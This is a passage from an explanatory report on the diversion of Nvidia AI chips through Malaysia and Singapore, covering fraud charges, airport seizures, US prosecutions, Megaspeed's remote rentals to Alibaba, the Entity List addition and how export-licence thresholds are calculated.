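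Police charged Lim in April 2026, at first only over the servers from Dell (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). In July they added money-laundering charges against the three Aperia officers and brought the first charges against companies, three from the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life. They also barred the sale of a house worth S$55 million (about US$42 million), which they say Wei bought partly with the proceeds of crime (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026).

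To win, prosecutors must show that the defendants lied to a supplier, but not that the servers held controlled chips or that any reached China. This suits Singapore because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In March 2025 Shanmugam also suggested that someone had made false statements in customs documents about the final destination, and Singapore Customs opened its own inquiry. None of the charges that police listed in July 2026 was under the customs laws.

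On 13 November 2026 police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that police allege the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, with reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions from May 2024 to February 2025 and reports 35 counts against NJ Global and six against Superphi. If police are right, servers that Aperia had promised to use within the group went to other buyers in transactions averaging 22 servers each.

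At eight GPUs each, 917 servers would hold about 7,300 chips, worth some US$235 million at US$32,000 a chip. Some or all of the servers may be part of the US$390 million of transactions reported earlier. But the new charges concern who acquired the servers, and the published accounts do not trace them to Malaysia or anywhere else.

Singapore has had trouble tracing the servers beyond its borders. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published on 12 November, says that companies under investigation exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". The investigation also covers Megaspeed, the cloud company that Washington later blacklisted (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). Police wanted to know whether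 the servers had gone on from Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore, and asked for records from the United States and the destination countries. The ministry said that Super Micro had given limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little, but it did not say what Malaysia had supplied.

Malaysia may have had few records to supply. In June 2025, four months after the raids, its trade ministry said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Anyone who sent the servers onward before then would have needed no Malaysian permit for AI chips, so police would have had no permit file to request. They could still have requested the ordinary export declaration, if the exporter had filed one and described the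 goods correctly.

No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July 2026, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, and Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Customs officers inspecting cargo at Kuala Lumpur's main airport on 5 June 2026 found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The servers had arrived by air in the airport's free zone, declared as "computer components" with Malaysia as a transit point, and were due to leave for another Asian country. Customs announced the seizure on 26 June and valued the chips at RM52.9 million (about US$13 million). Officials called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment but declined to give more details during the investigation, The Straits Times reported.

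*Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), citing the Malaysian news agency Bernama, describes a similar consignment found on 15 October. Officers inspecting a free-zone warehouse found 30 servers that had been declared as electronic components and had arrived under a single air waybill, the document that covers a consignment on a flight. Customs valued them at RM49.5 million and announced the seizure on 28 October, by which time it had made no arrests. The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another without the required permit, but the airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, would not name either country, according to Fortune.

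The two consignments were worth nearly the same, although the first had more than twice as many servers, so the average value per server was about RM735,000 (US$180,000) in June and RM1.65 million (US$400,000) in October. The October servers may have held newer chips, or more of them, or customs may have valued the two lots differently. Officials have not named the processors, so outsiders cannot check how fast they are or whether they fall under the permit rule. If all the value was in AI chips at US$32,000 each, the two consignments together would have held about 800 chips, roughly a ninth of what the 917 servers in the Singapore case could have held.

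Aspalila linked the October shipment to the network that officials suspect was behind the June attempt. At least five cases involve the same group, with seizures together worth more than RM100 million, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). But the two known seizures add up to RM102.4 million. Unless the true total is well above RM100 million, the other three cases must have been very small or left out of the total. Customs has offered no public evidence for the link, which may be based on shared forwarders, paperwork or suspects.

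Customs said that the syndicate used Malaysia as a transit point so that the servers could move onward without restrictions. Malaysia requires a permit even for transit, but the route could still make sense if officials or suppliers in the country of origin check cargo bound for China more closely than cargo bound for Malaysia, and if the smugglers expected nobody in Kuala Lumpur to open the boxes. China is a plausible destination, but Malaysian officials have not named it. Even if they do, the seizures could show only where someone meant to send the servers.

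### US prosecutions

American prosecutors have to prove more than prosecutors in Singapore because the offence they charge is the export itself. In two of their cases, they name Malaysia as part of the physical route.

In an indictment unsealed in November 2025, US prosecutors accused four people living in the United States of using Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy Nvidia GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand without licences. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors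 say the group falsified paperwork, drew up fake contracts and received over US$3.89 million by wire transfer from China.

Prosecutors say the goods went to other front groups in Malaysia and Thailand, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. The Justice Department's summary does not break down the 400 chips by country, so Malaysia may have handled all of them or only a few.

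In the other case, prosecutors in August 2025 accused two Chinese nationals of using ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, to export GPUs to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. The US Department of Justice said investigators found in the company's records a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The goods were worth tens of millions of dollars, according to The Straits Times, but the published summaries do not give Malaysia's share.

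Prosecutors also noted that those companies had never paid ALX Solutions for the goods (Export Compliance Daily, *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China*, 2025). On its own, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forwarder moves goods for somebody else and would not normally pay for them. The missing payment becomes significant if the export papers presented the forwarder as the customer, because the real customer then appears nowhere in them.

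The ALX case began with a complaint, an investigator's sworn statement that persuades a judge to allow an arrest. The Janford indictment came from a grand jury, which hears only the prosecution's side. Neither document is a finding of guilt.

Two other American cases have produced guilty pleas, but Malaysia played a smaller part in them or none. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that, in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston company and its owner admitted smuggling AI technology out of the United States, and the authorities seized over US$50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The news site CyberScoop reported that the owner received money from Chinese sources through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators could follow up the Malaysian payments, but the payments do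 not show that any chips entered Malaysia.

The second plea came in the much larger Super Micro case, in which Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that he and others sent servers to a Southeast Asian company and then diverted them to customers in China, in a scheme involving about US$2.5 billion of technology. The company was reportedly in Bangkok. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, a third defendant has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

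### What suppliers and inspectors could have noticed

Suppliers have the first chance to spot a suspicious buyer, before the goods ship. Some of the buyers in these cases had names that suggested an unrelated business. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor never took part in a property transaction and that its office address was a sham. NJ Global Financial faces 35 of the 41 counts over the servers from Aperia. A company's name proves nothing by itself, but a supplier can ask what the company did before it began buying AI servers, who its customers are and whether it employs anyone who can run them.

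A company's age is a less reliable sign of diversion. ALX Solutions was a new company, set up shortly after the United States began to require licences for the chips it exported. But a reporter at Shanmugam's press conference said that Luxuriate Your Life dated from 2021, before those controls existed, so a check for newly registered companies would have missed it. The check would also flag many honest cloud companies, because the region's data-centre boom is only a few years old.

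A buyer's claim to be the end user is easier to test because servers need somewhere to run. If the 917 servers were eight-GPU machines drawing about 10 kilowatts each, they would have needed more than 9 megawatts before cooling, and a data-centre operator could confirm a contract of that size. For an order billed in Singapore and delivered to Johor, which is not in itself a sign of fraud, the supplier should be able to get a matching address and power allocation. If the buyer says it will lease the servers out, as Li allegedly did, the supplier also needs the lessees' names, because they will be the ones using the chips.

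In both airport seizures, the goods were declared as "components", but the boxes contained complete servers. A customs officer who compares the description with the weight per piece, the declared value and an X-ray image has a fair chance of spotting this mismatch without knowing anything about chip speeds. Thirty servers with eight GPUs each, for example, weigh nearly four tonnes. Labels are less helpful because they can be faked. In Operation Gatekeeper, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse relabel Nvidia GPUs with the name of a company that did not exist. Those boxes could have reached Malaysia with labels that matched their papers.

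Another warning sign is that a server already has an onward booking when it arrives. The seized servers were in the airport's free zone and already due to leave the country. A forwarder or airline can often see such a booking before customs does. The booking matters most when the supplier believes the server will stay in Malaysia, but the supplier's record and the airline's booking are usually held by different companies, often in different countries. Nobody compares them unless a government asks for both, and Singapore's difficulty in getting information about Super Micro's sales shows how long that can take.

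Authorities learn about payments even later. A supplier knows who paid it, and a bank may know where the money came from, but a customs officer at the airport normally has neither piece of information. Investigators in the Janford case could trace wire transfers from China because they had the legal power to obtain bank records.

All these signs also occur in legitimate trade, which limits their use to inspectors. Suppose, for illustration, that five of every 1,000 server shipments are diversions, and that a given warning sign appears in 80% of diverted shipments and 10% of honest ones. Holding every shipment with that sign would catch four diversions and delay about 100 honest shipments. If two such signs were independent, holding only shipments with both would catch about three diversions and delay about ten honest shipments. A busy cargo airport could handle ten needless inspections far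 more easily than 100. The improvement would be smaller for signs that tend to occur together, such as a new company and a small staff.

Customs said the airport finds resulted from inspections, but did not say what, if anything, had led officers to check those boxes. The Singapore case began with a tip-off. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Malaysia now screens cargo for AI servers systematically or made these finds by luck, which strongly affects how many shipments it misses.

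Smugglers can also prepare for post-delivery checks. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the group set up dummy servers for auditors to inspect and used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers. These methods can fool an auditor who counts boxes and reads labels, so switching the machines on is a better test.

### What each case establishes

The table lists seizures and charges separately from convictions and from press allegations, because a seizure shows only that officials took the goods, and a charge shows only that prosecutors think they can prove an offence.

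| Case | Goods | Route | Status | Delivery to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life | Dell, Super Micro and Asus servers; transactions of about US$390 million reported in 2025 | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Charged, February 2025 to July 2026 | Not part of the fraud charges |
| Shi, Superphi and NJ Global | 917 servers | Not published | Charged, November 2026 | Not part of the charges |
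| Airport seizure, June 2026 | 72 servers, RM52.9 million | Through Kuala Lumpur to another Asian country | Seized | Stopped; destination not named |
| Airport seizure, October 2026 | 30 servers, RM49.5 million | From one Asian country through Kuala Lumpur to another | Seized | Stopped; destination not named |
| ALX Solutions | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars | United States to forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Charged, August 2025 | Alleged |
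| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s; ten supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | United States through Malaysia and Thailand | Charged, November 2025 | Alleged for the 400 A100s |
| Houston company and owner | Nvidia GPUs | Malaysia named only for payments | Convicted on guilty pleas | Smuggling out of the United States admitted |
| Sun, in the Super Micro case | Servers, in a scheme of about US$2.5 billion | Through a Southeast Asian company, reportedly Thai | Convicted on a guilty plea, October 2026 | Admitted |
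| Gigabyte servers | Servers shipped in late 2025 | To a buyer in Malaysia, then reportedly Shanghai | Alleged in the press | Reported sighting |

None of these cases proves that AI chips reached China through Malaysia. Sun's plea is the best proof of delivery to China through South-East Asia, since he admitted helping to divert the servers, but the public evidence places the intermediary in Thailand. The Janford prosecution could prove the Malaysian route if it succeeds and the evidence ties some of the 400 A100s to the Malaysian part of the journey. The maker of the Gigabyte servers recorded a sale to Malaysia, and their serial numbers were reportedly seen in Shanghai, but there is no public account of who moved them between the two.

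## Megaspeed and the renting of chips to Chinese customers

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, sells computing time on Nvidia chips that it keeps in rented data centres. Its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, recorded orders for about US$2.5 billion of servers and parts in 2024 and 2025. US officials suspect that chips Megaspeed held may have gone to China. Company records suggest that it bought many of its chips to serve Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, from data centres in South-East Asia. Many people in the industry thought US rules allowed such rentals. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Speedmatrix in November 2026, but there are no reports of criminal charges against either. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

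People in the industry call such companies neoclouds. Many in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, offer Chinese clients remote use of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Suppliers have difficulty telling an honest neocloud from a smuggler's front, because even an honest one is usually a young company that orders thousands of servers at a time for other people to use.

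### Ownership and early approval

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed later became its biggest buyer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). Four days is too short to check a new company's finances, customers and sites from scratch, although Nvidia may have known the business under another name. The US blacklisting notice lists "7Road International" as an alias, and press reports in 2025 described Megaspeed as a spin-off from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games company.

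Ownership matters because, since late 2023, US rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the goods are delivered. The rules could therefore have treated two identical servers going to the same building in Johor differently, depending on who owned the buyer. A supplier needs to trace the shareholdings to real people and find out who is paying, since a company with Singaporean owners on paper may depend entirely on Chinese money.

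The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The wider public heard of all this in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation); the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported.

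### What the US$13.3 billion counts

On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed documents that list 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about US$13.3 billion in total. The breakdown in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) shows that this sum includes customer deposits, data-centre leases, loans, amendments to earlier contracts and agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, although AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) opens by describing it as contracts for Nvidia hardware. Some entries overlap, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead.

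The total can count the same servers more than once. Speedmatrix recorded a US$547 million order for 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Another entry is a US$445 million agreement to supply computing from 2,248 "modules" to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The identical number suggests that Speedmatrix bought the servers to fulfil that contract, in which case the same machines account for almost US$1 billion of the total.

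A second pair of entries matches even more closely. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an order for 249 modules with GB300 Blackwell chips, worth US$804 million, plus US$136 million for additional parts. At about US$3.2 million each, the modules must be whole racks of 72 GPUs. The Apex deals include a US$1.1 billion supplementary agreement that adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, with delivery due by the end of February 2026. A GB300 rack performs about 180 petaflops at 16-bit arithmetic, and 249 times 180 is exactly 44,820. The headline figure therefore includes about US$2 billion for one set of racks, because it counts both the purchase and the rental.

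The largest entries are two refundable deposits from Apex in March 2025, one of US$2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell systems and one of US$1.52 billion for 440. Both entries amend an agreement that runs to March 2028, so the later one may partly replace the earlier one. Each deposit works out at about US$3.45 million per system, roughly what Speedmatrix paid for a rack, so the customer was in effect advancing the price of the machines.

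That arrangement has an innocent explanation, since a two-year-old company could hardly have borrowed billions on its own credit, and a large customer that wants capacity built for it may have to pay up front. But the rental is close to a purchase if the customer bears the whole cost, decides when to move the machines and receives them when the agreement ends. A purchase by an Alibaba subsidiary would have needed a US licence. The published entries do not include the contract terms, which an assessor would want to read closely.

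Most of Speedmatrix's servers came from Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023. At the time of these orders, a listing did not automatically cover separately incorporated affiliates, so buying from Aivres was not a breach in itself. The GB300 order is more awkward because it came a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and it went through another server maker. A chipmaker's refusal to sell to a buyer has little effect if its other customers keep supplying that buyer. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

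In a smaller purchase, Megaspeed's Singapore entity agreed to pay US$42 million for 166 H800 units, or about US$253,000 each. That was slightly more than Speedmatrix paid for servers with the better H100. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, and could no longer sell it there freely after the United States tightened its rules in late 2023. A neocloud could have bought the unsold stock cheaply, so it is unclear why Megaspeed agreed to such a high price.

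### Chips ordered and space to run them

We can estimate the chip count and power demand of the Speedmatrix orders using the same assumptions used earlier for Malaysia as a whole: eight GPUs per server, 1.4 kilowatts per H100 or H200, and 1.8 kilowatts per Blackwell chip.

| Speedmatrix orders | Value | Chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,450 H100 servers | US$843 million | 27,600 | 39 MW |
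| 3,066 H200 servers | US$746 million | 24,500 | 34 MW |
| 249 GB300 racks, with extra parts | US$940 million | 17,900 | 32 MW |
| Total | US$2.53 billion | 70,000 | 105 MW |

The best-documented space is much smaller. Malaysiakini, citing people who spoke to Bloomberg, reported that Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne Data Centers, a Singapore-based operator. That could run about 1,600 of the H100 or H200 servers, a quarter of the number ordered, leaving no power for the GB300 racks.

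But the records list other leases. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement with YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, for 96 megawatts over seven years for US$897 million. An August 2025 entry describes a proposed 100-megawatt facility from another company, Computility Technology, due in two phases during 2026. Even without that facility, the YTL and DayOne capacity would give Speedmatrix 114 megawatts, enough for everything in the table.

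If the H100 and H200 servers arrived before YTL's capacity was ready, they needed about 73 megawatts elsewhere. Three further leases, with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, were worth a total of US$241 million. At YTL's price per megawatt, that would pay for about 26 megawatts over seven years or 60 over three. DayOne was the international arm of GDS until early 2025, so the GDS lease may be DayOne's 18-megawatt lease under an older name. Speedmatrix could therefore have been short of space for a time, but The Straits Times listed only some of the largest deals, and some of the servers may never have arrived.

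Chips without a data centre have to be stored, which would fit Nvidia's statement that it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Storage is a plausible explanation when buildings run late, but it is expensive. At an assumed rent of US$2 per chip per hour, the owner of 50,000 idle chips would lose about US$73 million in rent a month. A buyer with a real customer waiting would normally have delivery schedules, construction reports and complaints documenting such a delay, and a supplier can ask for them.

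The same check should cover Megaspeed's other countries. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, which would need at least 190 megawatts of power. A chip missing in Johor may be in Bangkok or Jakarta, and the records include a transfer of 200 H200 servers between Megaspeed's own units for US$44 million. Visiting the sites in only one country therefore cannot establish whether chips have been lost, but an auditor can settle the question by checking all the sites against a single list of serial numbers within a few days.

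### The suspicion that chips went to China

Bloomberg reported the most specific evidence on 27 November 2026. The Business Times reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (US$14 million), and filings gave the rack's serial number. The other, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with GB200 chips at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Sending Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence.

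Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built it, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Kezhan had also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. Gigabyte at first declined to name its buyer. Three days later it said it had sold the equipment to a Malaysian customer, which it still did not name, and did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It believed it had since sent the same customer more small shipments, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Gigabyte also said it had shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*). It is unclear which government issued the licence; Taiwan has its own permits for strategic goods.

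A loan filing is good but not conclusive evidence of a machine's presence. The lender has money at risk and therefore a reason to inspect the collateral, but a dishonest borrower could copy a serial number from a rack it does not own. Gigabyte's records make it very unlikely that the number was invented, but they do not identify who sent the rack to China. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. Shuoyao describes its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

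The GB300 rack and 32 H200 servers identified so far hold about 330 GPUs, less than half of one per cent of the chips Speedmatrix ordered, and no public record traces them to Speedmatrix. There may well be more. The bank lent US$14 million, about four times what Speedmatrix paid for a GB300 rack, so it probably took other equipment as security too. Reuters also found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had raised finance against up to US$270 million of AI computing equipment, much of it at the same site. If all of that were Nvidia hardware at US$32,000 a chip, it would come to about 8,400 chips.

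Jensen Huang once said that these racks were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack stands two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but cargo aircraft and container ships routinely carry far heavier single items. The rack's size hinders smugglers less than it helps inspectors, who would easily notice one if they opened the crate.

Other accusations rest on weaker or contested evidence. Grunewald's figure of 240,000 smuggled chips comes from press reports about an executive linked to Megaspeed. It is nearly twice the number of chips the company reportedly imported, so either much of the alleged trade went through other companies or one of the figures is badly wrong. AsiaOne reports that the internal contract records do not show hardware reaching China.

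Megaspeed says that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business and says verifiable evidence does not support the reports. An internal investigation could settle whether hardware is missing if it matched purchase records to serial numbers and let an outsider check the machines, but a review of emails and contracts could not. Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations and that its policy is to comply with export controls.

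### The suspicion that Chinese firms used them remotely

Chips serving customers from a rack in Johor cannot be in Shanghai, so evidence that Megaspeed rented out particular machines counts against their diversion, unless the rental was a sham. The matching entries for the GB300 racks and the 2,248 H200 servers point towards rental to Apex, as do agreements for monthly computing services worth US$14 million to US$16 million each in late 2024. At US$2 per chip per hour, US$15 million a month would pay for about 10,000 chips, which would need 14 megawatts and fit into a site the size of the DayOne lease.

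AsiaOne reported that the documents do not name the people who used the computing power or show whether anyone logged in from China. Apex could have used the chips to serve Alibaba's cloud customers in Indonesia or Singapore, or to train Alibaba's own models for use in China. The company's location does not show which. Network logs and the accounts that submitted the jobs might, but the data centre's landlord would not normally have either. Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a tenant that brings in its own servers (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed*). The landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and may know only how much electricity the servers use.

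Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. This denial addresses the accusation of moving hardware, but it could be true even if Apex rented all the computing power listed in the records, because until November 2026 both companies could argue that renting broke no rule.

### Why renting was widely thought lawful

US export controls apply mainly to the movement of goods, software and technical information between countries or users, and remote access does not move the hardware. As early as 2009, BIS advised companies that providing computing capacity was a service and not in itself covered by its export rules, although software or technical data sent as part of the service could be.

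The rules of late 2023 closed one way round the ban on sales to China by requiring a licence to deliver controlled chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a company with no Chinese parent. On this reading, Alibaba's Singapore unit could rent a server in Malaysia without the licence it would have needed to own one. Members of Congress evidently saw a gap too, and in September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, though it did not become law in that Congress.

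BIS now disputes that the earlier rules permitted such rentals. Its position has some basis in guidance from May 2025, which warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew the provider would use them to train AI models for Chinese companies, and that those models would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. Because the test depends on knowledge and end use, it would cover a supplier who ignored clear signs of military work, but it hardly made every commercial rental to Alibaba unlawful. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for certain data centres that provide significant computing capacity to Chinese firms, which suggests that BIS did not think the old rules were enough.

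The dispute makes the date of a remote-access contract important to an assessor, since one signed in 2024 may have been lawful then but need a licence today. It also makes a customer's claim that it complied with export controls less informative than it sounds, because a company can say so truthfully while renting most of its chips to China.

### Supplier limits and the scale of the business

Private contracts were sometimes stricter than the law. Gigabyte said it told customers they could not rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities at all. Nvidia's reported 49% cap on its cloud partners' Chinese business is looser. Buyers of the same Nvidia chip could therefore face different terms depending on who built the server, and a buyer with servers under both sets of terms would have to keep them separate.

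The Speedmatrix orders show how difficult a percentage cap is to apply. If the H200 servers and GB300 racks that match the Apex agreements were for Apex, Apex would account for 51% of the chips in the table and 59% of the money. Its share of computing power would be higher, since a GB300 chip is much faster than an H100. These figures do not establish a breach of Nvidia's terms, because the orders may not have gone through and Megaspeed had customers and hardware in other countries. The result also depends on whether Nvidia counts chips, revenue or capacity, and over what period. A cap also does not distinguish between types of Chinese customer, so a partner with 10% of its business from a military laboratory would pass while one with 60% from a video game company would fail.

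Megaspeed was only part of a larger business in Malaysia. According to the industry estimate, about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That would be some 700 megawatts, almost seven times what all the Speedmatrix servers would need. The estimate covers every kind of computing, including shopping sites and video apps that Chinese companies run for users in South-East Asia, and it may be based on leases with Chinese tenants rather than use from China. If a third of the 700 megawatts powered AI chips, for example, that would be enough to run about 165,000 H100s.

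Remote access on that scale would be comparable to the flow of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI put at 466,000 by the end of 2025 in its median estimate. A provider can immediately cut off a customer's access to rented chips by closing the account, and can in principle see how heavily the customer uses them, whereas smuggled chips remain in China after the fraud comes to light. But renting gives a Chinese company large, working clusters with warranty support, while smugglers often deliver mixed lots of hardware that the buyer must repair.

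### The Entity List addition

BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and its customer Apex, in a rule filed on 23 November 2026 and scheduled for publication in the Federal Register on 25 November. The entries appear under three countries, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the rule.

| Country in the rule | Companies |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd.; PT Megaspeed International; Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd |
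| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore); Megaspeed International; Swiftdata |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

The News International described all three companies in the first row as registered in Malaysia, while Malaysiakini reported that Speedmatrix was registered in Singapore. The names instead suggest that Speedmatrix and MSFusion are Malaysian, since "Sdn Bhd" marks a Malaysian private company, and that PT Megaspeed International is Indonesian, since "PT" is the usual prefix for a company there. The Entity List groups companies by the addresses BIS has for them, and a company can have an address outside the country that registered it. Anyone screening orders should therefore check for all three names whatever the destination, including PT Megaspeed International on a shipment to Jakarta.

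BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies are diverting advanced computing goods or will do so. It did not find that diversion had taken place or say which chips or sites concerned it. The wording also leaves unclear how much remote access influenced the decision, because BIS refers to unauthorised "end uses" as well as end users.

The listing requires a licence for everything subject to US export rules, from a GPU to a replacement network card, and officials will presume that applications should be refused. It lets Speedmatrix keep its existing servers and does not in itself forbid customers to buy computing time on them. Its effect grows as parts fail and suppliers withdraw support. Landlords also have to consider their own lenders. On 24 November, the day after BIS filed the rule, DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end its contract with Speedmatrix.

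## When a US licence is needed for AI chips in Malaysia

Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it are on the Entity List, so suppliers need a US licence to send them AI chips. For other buyers in Malaysia, whether a licence is needed depends on how fast the chip is, where it is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters and what the buyer will use the chip for. Until 18 November 2026, a supplier could usually send Nvidia's H100 to a Malaysian company without a US licence. Since 19 November, suppliers have usually needed one unless the buyer has an American parent.

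BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out when a licence is needed. Most computers are too slow for the AI chip rules to apply.

### Is the chip fast enough?

BIS gives each type of controlled product a classification number. Fast chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. An AI server may instead have a number such as 5A992.z, because BIS also classifies equipment by its encryption functions. The letter z means that the product contains a 3A090 chip and that the AI chip rules apply, so a supplier shouldn't mistake a server invoiced as 5A992.z for ordinary office equipment.

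A chip's classification depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS adopted in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its revision of the first AI chip rules. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations. In practice, then, the formula multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length of the numbers. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and BIS uses the bit length that gives the highest result.

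The server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is about 15,800 either way, since 989.4 × 16 is 15,830 and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but the chip reaches that speed only when it can skip zeros in the data. BIS does not count that shortcut, so using the higher figure would wrongly double the TPP.

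A chip belongs in 3A090.a, the faster group, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it also meets a performance density threshold, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, and the threshold is 5.92. This test covers small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The H100 easily exceeds both thresholds, with a density of about 19. The older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. A slower group, 3A090.b, includes some chips below these levels.

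### Why US law applies to chips made in Taiwan

US export controls cover anything made in the United States, wherever it is now. They also cover some foreign products under what BIS calls foreign direct product rules. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that these rules can apply to non-US companies and overseas factories when they make goods with controlled American technology or software. Nvidia's chips fall under these rules because TSMC's fabs in Taiwan rely on American machines and software.

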